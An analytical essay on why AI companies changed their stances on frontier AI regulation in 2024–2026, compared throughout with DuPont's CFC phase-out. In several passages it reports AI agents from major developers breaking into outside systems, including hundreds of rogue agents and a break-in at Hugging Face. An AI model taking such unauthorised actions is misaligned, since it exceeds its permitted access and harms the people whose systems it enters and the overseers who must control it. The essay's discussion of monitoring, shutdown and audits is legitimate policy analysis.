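Fear of uneven rules should have moved all five companies, because the state laws apply to all of them. It explains OpenAI's position in June and Anthropic's draft bill in November, since both would have overridden some state laws. It doesn't explain why Anthropic endorsed California's law in 2025, when no federal rule was in sight, or why OpenAI asked for a stricter one in August. It could explain what Google, Meta and xAI did only if companies also respond to a threat by trying to remove it, as xAI did in Colorado with the Justice Department's help and Meta did by spending money on elections. But it doesn't predict which response a company would choose.

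If proof of harm moves companies, then OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose models broke into outside systems, should have asked for stricter law afterwards, and xAI should not have. OpenAI and xAI fit this prediction, but Google and Meta do not. Anthropic had supported binding rules for almost a year before it disclosed its incidents, so they at most confirmed its existing view. The intrusions also differed in severity. OpenAI's involved hundreds of agents, and a company with a smaller incident may treat it as a mistake in a test. Severity is a reasonable explanation for the exceptions, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any company's failure to move could be blamed on its incident being too small.

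The commercial explanation predicts support from companies that have already paid for the safeguards a law would require. It fits Anthropic, which had a safety plan before SB 53, and OpenAI's requests in September. Stanciuc makes this point when she says that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind. She lists tests of a model's alignment before release among Lehane's requests to Congress, but in his post he describes them as a safeguard OpenAI had adopted for Astra. The explanation does not fit Google, which is rich enough to build the same controls and would have gained as much from forcing smaller rivals to match them.

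The share offerings match the companies' positions on regulation, but with only four companies such a match is easy to find. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public and supported binding rules, while Google and Meta already had public shareholders and apparently did not support any new ones. If a trait belongs to two of the four companies and has nothing to do with regulation, there is a one in six chance that those two are OpenAI and Anthropic. With six such traits, all unrelated to one another, the chance that at least one matches is about 67%. Two other traits fit equally well, since OpenAI and Anthropic also earn nearly all their money from models and were both founded with safety as a stated purpose.

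Public opinion does not explain why Anthropic moved first either, because Google and Meta have larger consumer businesses and more to lose if the public turns against AI. By December outside pressure on all five companies had grown further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's task force on superintelligence had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. After that date, a company's support for audits will be weaker evidence of its motives, because it will be paying for them anyway.

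### What would tell the explanations apart

OpenAI's reversal is easier to explain in stages than as a whole. The May endorsement came before the intrusion, and the prospect of matching state laws explains it best, with embarrassment over the liability shield as a lesser factor. The August request is hard to explain without the intrusion. By September, too many things had happened within a few weeks to separate their effects: a stronger model, an essay by the chief scientist, new reports of rogue agents, a share offering and an election campaign. OpenAI itself cites the stronger model, and the dates fit that explanation, but they would fit equally well if the company had mainly wanted to repair its reputation.

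Maxwell and Briscoe faced a similar problem with DuPont and made progress because officials told them about the company's June 1986 internal review. The same kind of evidence would help with the AI companies.

The first draft of the August request would be the most useful document. If nobody at OpenAI had proposed monitoring during training before 20 July, the intrusion probably caused the decision; otherwise, it only sped it up. A request from the researchers who investigated the agents would support the company's account, while one from Lehane's staff after a briefing on the elections would support a political explanation.

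Internal forecasts would show more directly than any public evidence whether fear of uneven rules moved the companies. A company of OpenAI's size very likely estimates which state bills will pass and what each would cost. If those estimates rose sharply in the spring, they would explain why OpenAI made its request in May. If OpenAI also estimated what monitoring would cost Google or xAI, the charge that it wanted to burden competitors would become much stronger. Similar documents from Google and Meta would be just as valuable, because they might show that those companies considered the same request and why they decided against it.

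Some of this may come out sooner than DuPont's story did. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made Greg Brockman's private diary public in the spring of 2026. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want the new Congress, whose committees can subpoena documents, to examine how AI companies disclosed their safety incidents. Records written before the decision would be better evidence than later interviews, because OpenAI's executives will have reasons to describe 2026 favourably, as DuPont's officials had with the phase-out.

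## Whether companies still support rules that cost them something

Internal records could show why a company came to support regulation. Outsiders can more easily see how much regulation the company will accept, because sooner or later a particular rule threatens to cost it money. DuPont faced several such rules after March 1988.

### DuPont after the phase-out announcement

In the treaty talks, DuPont had asked for 20 to 30 years, which would have kept CFC factories running until sometime between 2007 and 2017. By 1991 it was pressing the EPA to move faster, and the American deadline became the end of 1995, sooner than the agency had first asked. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's executives had stopped dwelling on gaps in the science and were warning of the risks of delay, citing new measurements from an Arctic expedition.

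DuPont was much less willing to accept limits on HCFCs, the transitional replacements it was about to sell. When environmental groups proposed banning many of them, DuPont's Dwight Bedsole told Congress in January 1990 to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could soon do every job. DuPont also argued that the prospect of a ban would discourage investment, and that customers without an alternative would keep buying CFCs and release more chlorine. Congress still passed a law that would eventually ban HCFC-22, the most widely used replacement. By 1991 DuPont had accepted regulation of the most damaging HCFCs but insisted it needed others, such as HCFC-123.

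The chemistry partly supports that argument. HCFC-123 has less than 2% of the ozone-depleting potential of CFC-12, so a customer who used CFC-12 for one more year would do at least as much damage as one who used the same amount of HCFC-123 each year for 50 years. The argument is weaker for the more harmful HCFCs, which DuPont stopped defending first. DuPont also needed this argument for its sales plans, so it is hard to judge whether the company was sincere.

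DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995, although it had promised to stop by the end of 1994. It told the public that it had cut production for sale by 75% since 1986, had stopped production in Europe and Canada, and was continuing at the request of the US government. Some customers, such as carmakers, did not want to redesign their air conditioners early. DuPont said that stopping would have had no meaningful effect on its finances, and that it would be irresponsible to overrule governments that still considered the chemicals essential.

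Greenpeace and other environmental groups criticised the extension. On a less generous reading, DuPont was earning what it could from old factories, and the government's request gave it a respectable reason for doing so. Both accounts fit the facts. The government did make the request, but DuPont had announced the phase-out in 1988 without waiting for a government's permission.

DuPont gave up CFCs sooner than it had wanted to and fought for its next product. If AI companies behave the same way, they will put up little resistance to rules about describing their models, but they will resist rules that could delay or stop their next product, the model they are training now.

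### Plans, incident reports and whistleblowers

A duty to publish a safety plan costs companies the least. SB 53 required large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety plan, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such plans by July 2024, so the duty was new mainly for developers that had none. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

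A company can also rewrite its plan. The July 2025 text of SB 53 let a developer make a major change as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which a rule like this does not prevent. Such a rule may even encourage companies to write vaguer plans, since they can be fined for breaking their promises.

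Incident reporting is a greater burden, because a company must admit a failure while it is still dealing with it. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident to the attorney general. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Anthropic objected that the short deadline would distract the people handling the incident. SB 53 allowed 15 days, and the committee added a 24-hour deadline for incidents that put lives in imminent danger.

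The July 2025 version of SB 53 also defined incidents more narrowly, counting a loss of control only if it caused death, injury or loss of property. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules, but it might well have met SB 1047's definition. OpenAI could have disputed that, since SB 1047 was about mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. Still, in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to cover such conduct, which was close to a rule in SB 1047, the bill it had opposed two years earlier.

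Whistleblower protection is a small burden on a company unless it has something to hide, yet Anthropic tried to narrow it. In July 2024 it complained that SB 1047's protections could reach everyone from data labellers to food vendors and might lead employees to leak trade secrets over matters barely connected with catastrophe. It wanted to protect only the developer's own employees, and only when they reported false statements about a safety plan or failures to follow it. The final bill also protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing or managing catastrophic risk, and it covered reports of an unreasonable risk even if the company had broken no law. In August 2024 Anthropic leaned towards the bill but still called the protections too broad.

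### Audits and tests before release

SB 1047 would have required outside audits every year from January 2026. The auditor would have judged whether the developer had met all its duties, including taking reasonable care to avoid a catastrophe. Dario Amodei worried that a vague standard might distract auditors from the most important safety questions. He did not oppose outside audits in principle, and named them as one way to keep regulation adaptable.

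SB 53 included a milder audit requirement for a few weeks. The committee's staff compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, and Scott Wiener agreed to add yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give a market for auditors time to develop. The auditors would have checked only whether a company followed its own plan and whether the plan was clear enough to judge. Legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. Transformer concluded that, without audits, catching a company breaking its plan would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. It is unclear which companies, if any, asked for the removal, because the industry lobbied mostly in private.

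Illinois's SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported, then brought back yearly audits, starting two years later than SB 1047's would have. OpenAI opposed a bill with mandatory audits in 2024 and endorsed one in 2026, the clearest shift on any single provision, though its letter against SB 1047 had not singled out audits.

Tests before release cost companies more, mainly because of the consequences if a model fails. An early version of SB 1047 required developers to determine that a model was safe before they began training it. The software trade association SIIA and other groups opposed this in May 2024 (SIIA, 2024). The final bill moved the assessment to just before release. Developers would have had to assess whether the model could cause a catastrophe and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

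Anthropic had objected to precise, reproducible test plans, because nobody can list every test before a training run that lasts months. Rob Sherman, one of Meta's privacy executives, raised a broader objection, telling Wiener that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. That was a fair description of the science in 2024, though a legal duty to test also gives someone a reason to write the standards.

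SB 1047 would have blocked the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but the July 2025 text of SB 53 required the developer to publish its reasons for releasing a model despite a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's September 2026 request for mandatory federal testing leaves open which of these consequences a failed test should have, and most of the cost to companies depends on that.

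### Liability

SB 1047 allowed the attorney general to seek fines, damages and punitive damages. The fine for a first serious violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. Damages had no ceiling, so after a cyberattack that caused $500 million of harm, the fine would be a small part of the total.

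Anthropic's own proposal centred on liability. It accepted that a court should not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's use of a laptop, but argued that AI models are different because developers can train them to refuse to help with destruction. It also thought liability should appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they did not believe in and would pay only if they were wrong.

On that reasoning, a company that thinks catastrophe very unlikely should prefer liability to audits, which cost money every year. Most of the industry preferred the opposite. SB 1047's liability provisions drew some of the loudest opposition in 2024, and SB 53 passed without them. Companies may consider catastrophe more likely than they admit, but a simpler explanation is that they feared lawsuits over smaller harms, since SB 1047's penalties also covered ordinary injury and property damage. Opponents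 also argued that liability would hurt small developers.

The bills also differ in how a published safety plan affects a company in court. Under SB 1047, the plan's quality would have been one factor in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Illinois's SB 3444 would have given companies legal protection for being transparent. SB 53 had neither provision, but Transformer pointed out that judges and juries might still use published plans to decide what counts as reasonable care in the industry.

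OpenAI later disowned that shield, but it has not since asked for liability, and the list of federal requirements it published in September 2026 did not include it. Anthropic has been more consistent, from its 2024 proposal to the rival Illinois bill it backed in 2026.

Companies can also make a strict rule cheaper by getting it to cover fewer models. An early version of SB 1047 applied to any model likely to perform as well as one trained above the computing threshold. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* reports that legislators removed that clause after technology firms and trade associations objected. The final bill covered only models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The same article cites a projection that the cost of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate of decline, it would drop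 below $100 million in about 16 months, and the bill would no longer cover models of that size. The largest developers would have gained little from this, because their newest models cost far more.

### The power to stop a model

SB 1047's most expensive provision was a ban on releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a catastrophe. The bill also required developers to be able, before training began, to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under their control. SB 53, as amended by the committee, instead required developers only to disclose whether they could promptly shut a model down.

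Meta called SB 1047's obligations unrealistic for companies that release open-weight models. The problem was the release ban, which also took account of copies that others had modified slightly. A developer would have had to predict what strangers might do with its model, and it could not take the model back if it was wrong. The shutdown duty was not a problem because it did not apply to copies that other people controlled.

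Anthropic wanted to narrow the state's power to act before a disaster but not abolish it. In July 2024 it accepted enforcement against "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety". It asked the legislature to remove model deletion as a penalty and let the developer keep a minimal number of copies under strict security. The following month Wiener amended the bill and said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Amodei still thought the attorney general's power to seek court orders could be abused.

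Anthropic's draft federal bill of November 2026 includes a court-ordered halt close to the exception the company allowed in 2024, but with a federal agency in place of the state. Amodei wrote in 2024 that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry had established best practices. The two years ended in August 2026, and Anthropic's public position has moved in roughly the direction he expected.

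### Slowing down if rivals do too

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI systems were starting to help build their successors "across the industry". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators whether or not anyone else did, but it did not commit to slowing down on its own.

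Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", as the Indian news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had voluntarily delayed a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example shows that a company can sometimes delay a launch without its competitors doing the same, but a single delay costs much less than slowing research.

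DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol was conditional too, since it wanted no term of the treaty to favour European producers. American officials could meet this narrow demand, and DuPont could check the treaty's text to see that they had. DuPont did not insist that every country accept the same limits at once, and it supported a treaty that gave developing countries extra time.

Amodei's condition is much harder to meet. No text defines how much coordination would be enough, and no negotiator can promise that Chinese developers will join. American companies may also break antitrust law if they agree among themselves to limit what they produce, so they probably need a government to set the limit. A company can therefore sincerely endorse a slowdown without ever having to carry it out.

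Promises alone can work when no company gains by breaking them. Suppose two companies each earn 85 if both slow down and 75 if neither does, because accidents cost them both. A company that slows down alone earns 40. If racing while the other slows down would earn 80, neither gains by cheating, and each needs only to trust that the other will keep its word. Evaluators inside both companies could provide that trust. But if racing alone would earn 110, each company gains 25 by cheating, so the agreement needs a penalty larger than 25. The Montreal Protocol used import bans to penalize countries that stayed out.

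The White House accord of 29 September has no penalty. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (2026). Its terms are the same for all the leading American developers, which partly meets the condition that rivals be bound too, but none of its three measures would slow any of them down. The signatures of Meta and xAI suggest that even companies that have endorsed no audit law now tolerate outside audits, at least while they can choose the auditor and nobody can fine them.

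### Where support stops

For each company, the table shows the costliest rule that the company or its head had publicly accepted by the end of 2024, and the position in December 2026.

| Company | By the end of 2024 | By December 2026 | Where support stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | federal measures that put no duty on it | mandatory audits; monitoring of models in training | liability; any specific text that would halt a model |
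| Anthropic | published plans, with liability after a catastrophe | the same, plus audits and a court-ordered halt | slowing down alone |
| Google | voluntary commitments | EU code of practice; voluntary federal testing and audits | new binding American rules |
| Meta | voluntary commitments | voluntary audits | any new binding rule |
| xAI | Musk's support for SB 1047, including its release ban | safety chapter of the EU code; voluntary testing and audits | new binding American rules |

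OpenAI changed its position the most. Anthropic accepted more legal obligations, but in the same period it dropped its promise to pause whether or not others did, so it now relies more on rules that bind everyone. DuPont's record is similarly mixed, since it helped speed up the American deadline but missed the earlier one it had set for itself.

Musk appears to have moved the other way. He supported SB 1047, the strictest of the state bills, when it could still have become law. Since then, xAI has sued over Colorado's AI Act and has not endorsed any bill comparable to SB 1047. Colorado's law covered AI much more broadly, so opposing it does not contradict his earlier position. His silence on SB 53 and SB 315 is harder to explain, because both required less of xAI than SB 1047 did.

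Google and Meta have accepted more voluntary measures, but no American law requires them to do anything they have publicly asked for. Their position on audits will become clearer when Illinois's requirement takes effect in January 2028. Before then, a company that regrets the cost can ask the state to postpone the requirement. There can be good reasons for a delay, as there were when DuPont's customers and the US government wanted an extra year of CFCs.
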